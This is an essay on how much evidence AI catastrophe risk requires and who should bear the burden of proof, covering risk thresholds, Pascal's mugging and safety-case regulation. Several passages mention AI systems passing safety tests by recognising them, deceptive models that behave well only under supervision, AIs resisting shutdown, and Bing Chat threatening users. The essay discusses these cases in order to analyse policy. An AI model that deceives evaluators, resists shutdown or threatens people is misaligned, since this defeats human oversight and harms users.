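The lost benefits could be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years if they survive its launch. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

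If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit on acceptable risk would be 33%. Many people would also refuse to trade 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400 years. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for such preferences, and for the option of waiting while safety research advances. A long wait is unnecessary if that research moves quickly and nearly useless if it moves very slowly. The best delay is therefore usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

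Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds this kind of argument for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive. Counting future generations would add far more to the possible loss than to the harm from a few years' delay, and Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be best by that standard.

We can also compare the lives a pause might save with those lost by delaying AI's benefits. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the 8 billion now alive. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year pause that halved the risk of extinction would be worthwhile at risks above about 1.6%. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, the threshold would be about 0.16%, just above the sceptics' median. But a one-year pause may remove much less than half the risk. If it removed a twentieth, the two thresholds would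 be about 16% and 1.6%.

The benefit of a pause also depends on when it happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which researchers can use a pause to learn about safety. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start raises the chance of survival by about 12%. If companies also move their research computing power into safety work, the gain is about 29%. After about 16 months, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and the new knowledge can prevent few later dangers. These figures depend on the scenario, but they show why a government might have to decide before the evidence is good.

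*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that AI would greatly accelerate economic growth only after taking over from humans, whose decisions would otherwise slow it. If that is right, any precaution that keeps people in control gives up most of the extra growth. A country that pauses alone may also lose its lead to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can still be in a country's own interest if the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence would exceed the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. Governments that accept this argument can still disagree about how large or how likely that loss is.

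### Putting a price on the risk

US government agencies value saving a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this valuation of life to AI, counting only people alive today. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't treat that as the ideal amount.

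In Jones's main case, people face a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that people should spend 15.8% of output every year if the risk is 1%, and nothing if it is 0.1%.

The 15.8% looks too high by Jones's own valuation. Over ten years, it would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption but lower the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth at most 0.6 years of consumption. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. Counting all ten years in the cost raises the risk needed to justify any spending in his main case from about 0.24% to about 2.4%, so a 1% risk would justify none.

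That result depends on his pessimism about what money can achieve. If spending a tenth of a year's output removed half of the removable risk, the threshold would return to 0.24%. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could therefore reasonably disagree about spending if one thinks safety research works and the other doesn't.

### Sagan on nuclear winter

Sagan, who made the maxim famous, also argued from the size of the stakes. He begins *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) by stating that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less serious matters. He then calls on the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals by more than 90% to guard against a catastrophe he admits might not happen.

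Sagan and his colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities and dust from explosions would block sunlight and cool the continents. They examined several dozen possible wars. One of the smallest, with 1,000 explosions over cities and less than 1% of the total power of the world's strategic weapons, still caused severe cooling. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together had nearly 50,000 nuclear weapons. Since the threshold was uncertain, he thought a prudent government would assume a value below the low end of the range.

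Critics called such claims unproved and alarmist, as critics of claims about AI risk do now. Sagan replied that nobody could test the effects of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". He accepted that some undiscovered effect might save us, but he thought it "wise to contemplate the worst" when the matter was so serious, especially if the probability of the worst was not extremely small.

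Sagan's demand for better evidence is compatible with his call for action. He first gave reasons to think a nuclear winter was plausible, including a physical model, half a dozen confirming calculations and scrutiny by almost 100 scientists at a conference. He then argued that governments should act without certainty. People who warn of AI catastrophe can point to incidents and experiments, but they have no comparable model that connects a misaligned system to human extinction. Sagan's example therefore supports precaution against AI less strongly than it supported cutting nuclear arsenals.

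Sagan also argued that the stakes would be a million times greater in extinction than in a war that killed hundreds of millions. He estimated that some 500 trillion people would still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at its present size. Multiplying the loss in the first example by a million would lower the action threshold from 0.2% to two in a billion. At that threshold, almost any claim that the world will end might seem to deserve a response.

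### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (not Hume's critic Richard Price) summed up this kind of reasoning in the slogan "big bang, low bar." *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk from AI and called for attention to present harms. He saw no reason to choose between the two concerns, and he thought the editors could not have had enough expertise to be as certain as their dismissal required.

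His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. The night before the launch, they argued for a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

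Shuttles had flown 24 missions without such a disaster. If the engineers' figure was right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79%. The safe record therefore favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by less than 1.3 to 1, far too little to justify ignoring a specific warning about the cold.

Price concedes that the AI case is less clear than the Challenger case. Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, and his colleagues had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet designed the kind of AI that people fear most. But Price also points out that an AI failure could kill eight billion people, while the Challenger disaster killed seven. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in every 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the species.

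That bound is hard to defend. Airlines measure risk per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent. If AI would save many lives, a ban might cause more deaths than it prevented at a risk of 1 in 10 million, or even 1 in 1,000. Price also moves from the risk that deserves attention to the risk that people should accept, though the two have different thresholds. Investigating a danger takes few resources, so even a small probability can justify it. Stopping a technology means giving up much more, so it needs a higher probability. His slogan works well for investigation, but for more drastic measures we also have to know how much we would give up.

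### The costs of error in science

Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what would happen if they were wrong. Hospitals admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

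The philosopher Richard Rudner had made a similar argument in 1953. He reasoned that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be, he argued, should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

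Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave other people to decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure. The scientist must also have decided that the analysis was good enough to publish.

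Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful for AI, even if nobody can follow it perfectly. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% but reports 1% to be on the safe side. The government acts on any risk above 0.2%, a threshold that already allows for the size of the loss. It therefore takes a precaution that the researcher's real estimate would not have justified, because both of them adjusted for the stakes. Sagan's article contains a mild example. To provide "a small margin of safety", he left out a preliminary estimate that air circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30%, though he also left out an effect that might have prolonged the cooling.

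### Chappell's argument for AI safety

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to make the case for precaution with as few assumptions as possible. He starts from the premises that humanity will eventually develop artificial superintelligence and that we should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. He argues that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even if AI improves slowly, people might gradually lose power to it. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precaution, because we shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.

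Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance that it arrives and causes a catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, the combined risk would be 0.1%. That would justify a precaution with a threshold of 0.02% but not one with a threshold of 0.2%. His argument therefore supports research and inexpensive safeguards better than a long pause, though he leaves the choice of measures open.

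On a forum copy of the post, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one reader replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The reader thought that superintelligence had far less than a 1% chance of arriving in any given decade, and that language models lacked abilities it would need, such as recognising which skills they were missing and learning them. In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine, and a general-purpose electronic computer did not exist until a century later.

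Chappell replied that claiming something will happen is very different from claiming that it has a better than 1% chance. Lovelace's contemporaries could have thought rapid progress unusually likely in their own time and still been about 99% sure it would soon hit an obstacle. He also could not believe that the present would fall outside the 50 or 100 greatest periods of progress in computer science before superintelligence. The results in mathematics later that year support his rejection of such a low estimate, although they don't show that superintelligence is close.

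The same reader had another objection, which applies whatever the date. Even if the risk is real, safety research may achieve nothing because researchers can't study a technology that doesn't exist yet, and many people are already working on the problem. In the formula, both points lower r, the fraction of the risk that an extra precaution removes. Retraining has since reduced some kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, so research can achieve something. It is less certain that research will work on much more capable systems, and people who want to spend more on it need evidence that it will, as well as evidence of the danger.

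### Pascal's mugging

If large stakes lower the evidence needed, someone can try to win any argument by describing larger stakes. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth. If the stranger promises more than $100 trillion, Pascal's expected gain exceeds the $100 he would hand over.

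Chappell is inclined to answer that astronomical promises should make us proportionately more doubtful. If Pascal becomes ten times more doubtful each time the stranger multiplies the promise by ten, the offer never improves. Chappell finds it much more credible that preventing extinction has astronomical value, because humanity's future really could be enormous. Someone who doesn't share that judgement could apply the same proportionate doubt to the 500 trillion future people in Sagan's calculation.

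Price thinks the problem is irrelevant to AI, since people are not claiming tiny probabilities. This is right for estimates of 1% or more. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so the argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Even a 0.12% chance means nearly 10 million.

But a claimant can also invent a probability. If the stranger told Pascal that his chance of returning was 1%, Pascal would have no reason to believe that either. Estimates of AI risk are better than the stranger's only if they rest on something other than the size of the loss, such as how AI systems behave or how well developers can control them. As a rough test, another of Chappell's readers proposed taking a technology minimally seriously if several of the world's largest or most innovative companies are trying to build it and leading scientists think they may succeed,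 and being much more doubtful if nobody serious is working on it.

A tiny reduction in a large risk can also resemble the mugging. A government programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would clearly be worth a great deal. But a donor whose gift lowered it by one part in a trillion would again be relying on a tiny probability. The gift would prevent less than a hundredth of one expected death among people now alive, so the donor could easily find a better use for the money unless future generations counted heavily.

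### The same argument in religion

Religious apologists also argue that high stakes should reduce the evidence needed, so we can ask whether the argument for AI precautions would prove their case too. In *“Extraordinary claims need…” What, exactly?*, Wartick reports a version by the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig. A person with a fatal disease would be desperate to try an experimental treatment without waiting for complete proof that it works. Likewise, Craig argues, Christianity would matter so much if true that even a one-in-a-million chance makes it worth looking into.

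This argument gives a reasonable case for looking into Christianity if doing so takes little effort, but it gives no reason to believe in Christianity. Similarly, a patient can have reason to try a drug without believing that it will work. The case for investigating AI risk has the same limit. It can justify paying for research, but the fact that a catastrophe would be terrible doesn't show that it is probable.

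The usual objection to Craig is that many religions claim to matter this much, and nobody can investigate them all. Wartick answers that the existence of many religions doesn't make them all false, and that people can use the available evidence to choose where to begin. The problem is harder if a religion demands commitment, because following one may mean offending the god of another. The possible gains and losses are then equally large on both sides, so we can't use the stakes to choose between them.

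Bostrom argues that superintelligence could help humanity avoid other existential dangers, so forgoing it would leave us exposed to them. If building AI and not building it could each lead to extinction, the size of the loss appears on both sides and largely cancels out. We then have to compare the probabilities, so the quality of the evidence still matters.

One commenter on Chappell's post compared belief in near-term human-level AI with belief in Hinduism, which has about 1.2 billion followers, including far more professors and scientists than the AI view has. The commenter asked whether we should therefore give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being right about the universe. Another replied that religious claims are often openly supernatural or conflict with known physics, while highly capable AI would break no physical law. That is a good reason to give the two claims different priors,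 but it doesn't tell us how large the prior for AI catastrophe should be.

### The precautionary principle

In its strict form, the precautionary principle holds that nobody should do anything potentially catastrophic until they have shown it to be safe. The standard objection is that this would forbid every option, because nobody can show that either building superintelligence or pausing is safe. Building it might kill everyone, but a pause might hand the lead to a careless developer or leave people without a cure for the next pandemic. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between dangerous surgery and eventually dying of the disease.

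The action threshold avoids this problem because it includes the dangers of a precaution as well as its benefits. If a pause would prevent one route to extinction but open another, r is the net reduction in risk. If r is negative, no probability of catastrophe would justify the pause. Unlike the strict principle, the formula can support going ahead with a risky technology, or taking one precaution but not another.

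Someone can want companies to test AI models before release without thinking that companies must prove them perfectly safe, though critics of precaution sometimes treat these two positions as the same. An inexpensive test that catches some dangerous models may be worth running even at the sceptics' estimate of the risk. But a supporter of an indefinite ban can't rely on that reasoning alone, because a ban has far greater downsides and the risk must be higher to justify one.

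### Whether governments can use such estimates

The threshold is useful only if we have some idea whether the probability is above or below it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we don't. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think we should ask the same of forecasts of AI catastrophe, and consider three ways of justifying a probability.

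Inductive estimates are based on similar past events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to AI catastrophe. Price would answer that AI differs from other risks only in degree. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle's seals in freezing weather, but officials still had to decide whether to launch.

Deductive estimates come from a reliable model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to the rare large ones. People have tried to forecast AI by comparing the computing power it needs with that of the human brain, but this method is much less reliable than the asteroid model. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will match the brain would not show whether people could control it.

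Estimates based on forecasters' judgement vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The written explanations contained few quantitative models and much speculation, for instance that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

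We can't tell whom to trust about very small risks from a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet under one common scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, and under another, about a trillion. The error could change a policy decision, because many thresholds for action lie between one in a million and 1%.

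They also suspect that many estimates are too high, partly because people worried about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also heavily penalize forecasters who give a near-zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

None of this justifies acting as if the risk were zero, since a government that takes no precautions is also relying on a judgement about probability. As Price points out, people managing risks usually have to work with rough and disputed estimates. A range of estimates can still be enough to decide on some precautions. If plausible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, a precaution with a threshold of 0.02% is worth taking throughout the range, and one with a threshold of 40% is never worth taking. The dispute over numbers matters for precautions whose thresholds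 fall within the range.

A measure's other benefits can also make the exact probability of catastrophe less important. For example, stronger security at AI companies would help prevent ordinary theft as well as keep dangerous models away from criminals. If preventing ordinary theft were enough to justify the cost, the action threshold for catastrophe would fall to zero, and a sceptic could support the measure without accepting any estimate of AI risk.

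Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument concerns measures without such benefits. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially if the burden falls mostly on a few groups. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the companies and researchers who want to use those models but might lower the risk for everyone. A forecaster's bare statement that the risk is 5% would give those companies and researchers little reason to accept the restriction. They could reasonably expect the government to explain how open release might lead to catastrophe, why restricting it would prevent that and what evidence would lead the government to lift the restriction.

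## Who carries the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify a restriction on AI before imposing it, while many people who fear AI catastrophe want companies to justify a powerful model before building or releasing it. Each demand puts the burden of proof on the other side, which loses if it can't provide a justification.

People use "burden of proof" to mean three different things. In an argument, whoever makes a claim should support it. In forming a belief, everyone has to weigh the evidence, no matter who made the claim. In an institution such as a court or a drug regulator, a rule determines which side loses when neither has proved its case. A juror may think that the defence lawyer argued badly and that the defendant is probably guilty, and still have to vote for acquittal.

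### The burden in argument

According to *Burden of Proof* (1998), which examines media debates about astrology, parapsychology and UFOs, the burden in ordinary argument falls on whoever challenges accepted opinion. Someone who claims that 2 + 2 = 5, for example, has to argue for it. Accepted opinion on the risk of AI catastrophe is hard to identify because superforecasters, AI researchers and the American public give such different answers.

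Another popular rule puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) reject it in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, partly because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "AI will escape human control" becomes "people will not keep control of AI". The paper also gives a case where the rule is wrong. Historians make a positive claim when they say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, but the evidence is so strong that the burden now falls on anyone who denies it.

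Someone who denies a claim can take on a burden of proof even when the claim is weak. Truzzi (1987), in *On Pseudo-Skepticism*, argued that a true sceptic says only that a claim is unproved, and so has nothing to prove, while a critic who says the claim is false has made a claim too. Truzzi objected to critics who noticed that the subject of a telepathy experiment could have cheated and concluded that the subject must have. The opportunity to cheat makes the experiment much less convincing, but proving that the subject cheated requires further evidence.

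By this standard, a critic who says only that nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe needs no further evidence, but one who says that the risk is negligible, or that the warnings are a sales technique, does. The same applies to people who worry about AI. When a model passes a safety test, they can fairly point out that it may have recognised the test, which makes the result weaker evidence of safety. But if they say that the model was only pretending to be safe, they need evidence of that.

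Pigliucci and Boudry borrow a comparison from the nineteenth-century writer Whately, who likened the side without the burden of proof to troops in a fort. The troops may be safe while they stay inside, but they lose if they go out to fight. Critics of AI warnings often take on a burden of proof without noticing, by moving from the claim that the warnings are unproved to the claim that they are false, because the two claims seem similar.

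Smaller burdens of proof also shift between the two sides during an argument. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to support the prediction as a whole, and critics may ask how it would happen. When prominent AI researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, the AI professor Cristianini replied in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* that such wording was bound to create alarm, and he reasonably asked for more specifics. If the signatories answer that an AI might resist being switched off, and a critic replies that people could always cut the power, the critic has to support that claim.

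### The burden in belief

Truzzi's sceptic withholds belief and carries on with conventional science. This does little harm when the subject is telepathy. With AI, carrying on as usual means companies keep building more capable systems. A government that has no opinion about the danger and lets them continue acts the same way as one that thinks the risk is too small to justify precautions.

Pigliucci and Boudry put the "evidential" burden of proof on the side whose claim has the lower prior. To stop people from choosing priors that suit them, they would rely on agreement among the relevant experts. This works well for UFOs, because most astronomers think it extremely improbable that aliens have crossed interstellar space to visit us. AI researchers, however, disagree widely about the probability of AI catastrophe, and their median estimate is around 5%, so the approach works badly there.

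People also disagree about who the relevant experts are. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that most AI researchers are not experts on AI safety, just as an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. But ufologists could say the same about astronomers. Pigliucci and Boudry answer the ufologists that a field gains authority by convincing scientists outside it. AI safety has convinced some of these scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in AI research generally, but not LeCun or Mitchell. So neither side can cite expert opinion instead of supporting its estimate.

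Missing evidence can count against a claim, but only if we would expect to find that evidence were the claim true. Fossils form so rarely that biologists expect gaps in the fossil record, so the gaps creationists point to are weak evidence against evolution. But if alien spacecraft often visited Earth, we would expect to have better evidence than blurry photographs by now.

The same reasoning applies when an AI company publishes no safety results. Suppose companies with safe models would publish 90% of the time and companies with dangerous models 30% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 7. If companies rarely publish, say 10% of the time with a safe model and 5% with a dangerous one, silence hardly changes the odds. A legal duty to publish makes silence stronger evidence of danger, because companies with good results then have no reason to keep quiet.

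### How institutions assign the burden

Institutions consider how bad each kind of error would be, as Douglas thinks scientists should. Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden of proof assigned this way "prudential". For example, wrongly calling a food additive safe may be much worse than wrongly calling it harmful, so the manufacturer should have to show that it is safe.

A court can use the costs of error to decide how sure it has to be. Let I be the harm of convicting an innocent person, G the harm of acquitting a guilty one, and p the probability of guilt. Convicting does less expected harm than acquitting if:

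p > I / (I + G)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt has to be above 10/11, or about 91%, to justify a conviction. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly are in a lawsuit over money, anything above 50% is enough. Courts don't really calculate this way, but this reasoning explains why criminal courts demand more proof than civil ones. It also applies to safety: if approving a dangerous aircraft is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the regulator should be at least 99.9% sure that the aircraft is safe.

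*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) points out that in mature high-risk industries, the developer or manufacturer usually has to show that risks are acceptably low. The table compares a criminal trial with three such examples from the United States.

| Decision | Who has to show something | What they have to show | Standard of proof | If they show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
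| Criminal conviction | The prosecution | The defendant committed the crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant goes free |
| Approval of a new drug | The company | The drug works and is safe enough for its intended use | "Substantial evidence" that it works, normally from controlled trials, plus adequate safety tests | The drug stays off the market |
| Licence for a reactor | The applicant | The plant adequately protects the public | "Reasonable assurance", including an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years | Nobody may run the plant |
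| Certification of an airliner | The manufacturer | The design meets the safety rules | Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable, around one in a billion flight hours | The airliner can't carry passengers |

None of these standards requires certainty. Regulators approve drugs that harm some patients, and they license reactors knowing that an accident is possible. The applicant has to keep the risk below a limit that the public has accepted through its institutions.

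Institutions also consider who has the information. A drug company designs the drug and can run trials on it, so it can supply the evidence more easily than its future patients. If regulators had to prove the drug dangerous, the company would gain by not looking for problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their own products, because an opposing lawyer could show those documents to a jury. A company that must prove safety to get a licence can't follow that advice.

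The prosecution carries the burden of proof in criminal trials, even though defendants often know better than anyone whether they are guilty, because the harm of punishing innocent people outweighs the convenience of making the best-informed person explain. For aircraft and drugs, the harm of a mistake and the manufacturer's better knowledge are both reasons to place the burden on the manufacturer.

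By contrast, companies mostly release ordinary software without anyone's permission, and Yampolskiy notes that users typically have to accept terms in which the developer disclaims responsibility for whether it works. AI companies inherited these practices. The dispute over their burden of proof is partly about whether a very capable model is more like a word processor or an airliner.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

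Yampolskiy thinks that AI developers, like the makers of any other product, have to show that what they make is safe. For him, that means safe whatever the system learns, wherever people use it and for however long. He admits that this is a very high standard and compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, which he calls impractical. He expects the task to be harder with AI. Requiring such proof would amount to a ban, so his argument supports putting the burden on developers better than it supports his standard of proof.

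*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) proposes a burden of proof closer to that in aviation. It argues that nobody should treat powerful new models as "safe unless proven unsafe", because current tests can easily miss problems and governments may not acquire enough expertise in time. Since developers know their own systems best, they should present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case identifies what could go wrong, describes the precautions and makes claims that others can check. Governments would set the limits, employ experts to examine the argument and hold developers liable if their claims turned out to be false.

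Requiring safety cases also has a political advantage, because the requirement becomes demanding only as models become more dangerous. A developer can easily show that a weak model lacks the ability to escape human control. If the sceptics are right that AI will stay controllable or improve slowly, safety cases will remain fairly easy to make.

Wasil and colleagues give an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for the probability of a widespread loss of control. This is extremely strict, since even the 0.12% forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's median sceptic is 120 times as high, although that forecast covers every developer and most of a century. Wasil and colleagues don't give a period for their limit, and a regulator would have to set one.

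One test that Wasil and colleagues suggest addresses models that behave well only under supervision. Someone trains 100 models, an unknown number of them to deceive, and gives them to the developer with examples on which they all behave identically. To pass, the developer has to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from examining models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

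Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues on ethical grounds that AI companies should have to demonstrate convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk of catastrophe is small. He imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks they are risking.

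Häggström argues that if everyone had to consent, any one person could block a project that affected many people, and technological progress would stop. He therefore wants collective consent through elections in which voters understand the risk and candidates debate it. A developer's own tolerance for risk still can't settle the matter, as the taxi example shows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2% per release, humanity would be more likely than not to die out within 35 releases.

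### The case against

Some negatives can be proved, though critics object that none can. Pigliucci and Boudry say that they could easily prove they weren't carrying a million dollars by emptying their pockets, but that nobody could watch the whole planet to prove that no alien spacecraft ever lands. A developer can test the claim that a model can't copy itself out of a particular computer network, much as someone can check a pocket, whereas the claim that no AI will ever cause a catastrophe is closer to the one about spacecraft. A reasonable regulator would ask developers to prove only testable claims, though listing all the relevant ones is hard for a model that millions of people use in different ways.

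Demanding that people prove their innocence can also be unjust. Senator Joseph McCarthy once accused someone of Communist connections because nothing in the files disproved them. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that logic alone doesn't show what was wrong with this, since a biologist reasons the same way in assuming that a new species uses DNA. McCarthy's reasoning was unfair because a false accusation could ruin an innocent person. A company that fails to get a licence suffers less. It loses money and time, and its customers lose a useful product, perhaps one that would have saved lives.

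Another objection is that such rules benefit large companies. *The Precautionary Empire*, from Andreessen's investment firm a16z, argues that groups that campaign for oversight often help to entrench the companies already in power. It compares this to an alliance of "baptists and bootleggers", in which idealists campaign for a restriction and opportunists profit from it. If a safety case cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, and half that of a company that brings in $40 million. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in this dispute. That is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers and less capable models.

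Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection from liberty, that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to give reasons. This is compatible with a licensing system in which applicants must prove safety. Legislators first have to justify the licensing law to the public, and each applicant then has to justify getting a licence. Few people think that requiring airlines to use certified aircraft unjustly restricts their liberty, because the reasons for certification are good and passengers' lives are at stake. Those who want a similar law for AI have to give comparable reasons. They can't argue for the law by saying that the burden of proof is on developers, because the law is what would put it there.

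### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In September 2024, the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, saying that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. That December, Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only when they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, had also written that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies in response.

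Casper and colleagues answered in February 2025 that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies control much of the information outsiders would need. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study their products. Five of the 17 researchers who had called for a high standard of evidence had ties to industry that their article didn't disclose.

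Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades saying the science was too uncertain to justify action. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But companies will ask for more evidence whether an alarm is true or false, so we can infer very little about the danger from their requests.

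Casper and colleagues' better argument separates two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, just as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like the requirement that food companies print nutrition facts on labels. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 process goals include registration of advanced models, risk assessments by both developers and outsiders, whistleblower protections and reporting of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 by February 2025, and the United States had met only one, the creation of a government institute to study AI.

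Supporters of registration and outside assessment may underestimate the drawbacks. Registering a model takes only some paperwork, but a thorough outside assessment could delay a release and expose trade secrets. A government also needs some reason to collect this information about AI and not about video games. That reason can be much weaker than proof of danger, and evidence that outsiders lack basic facts about a powerful technology provides much of it.

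The two camps agreed on more than their slogans suggested. By July 2025 all 17 researchers had joined others in recommending that governments encourage tests before release, protect independent researchers from legal threats and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. This time they listed their industry ties. They still wanted evidence to guide policy, but agreed that governments should also use policy to help produce that evidence.

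### Where the burden lies in late 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Unlike aircraft certification, neither system requires a developer to convince a regulator that its product is safe before release, so a developer that discloses only what the law requires can still go ahead with a release.

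Some companies have voluntarily accepted more of the burden. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The early review matters because, as Häggström points out, the people who test a model before release are already exposed to it. But OpenAI sets this procedure itself, whereas in the system Bengio and colleagues proposed, a government would set the limits and the developer could not be the final judge of its own case.

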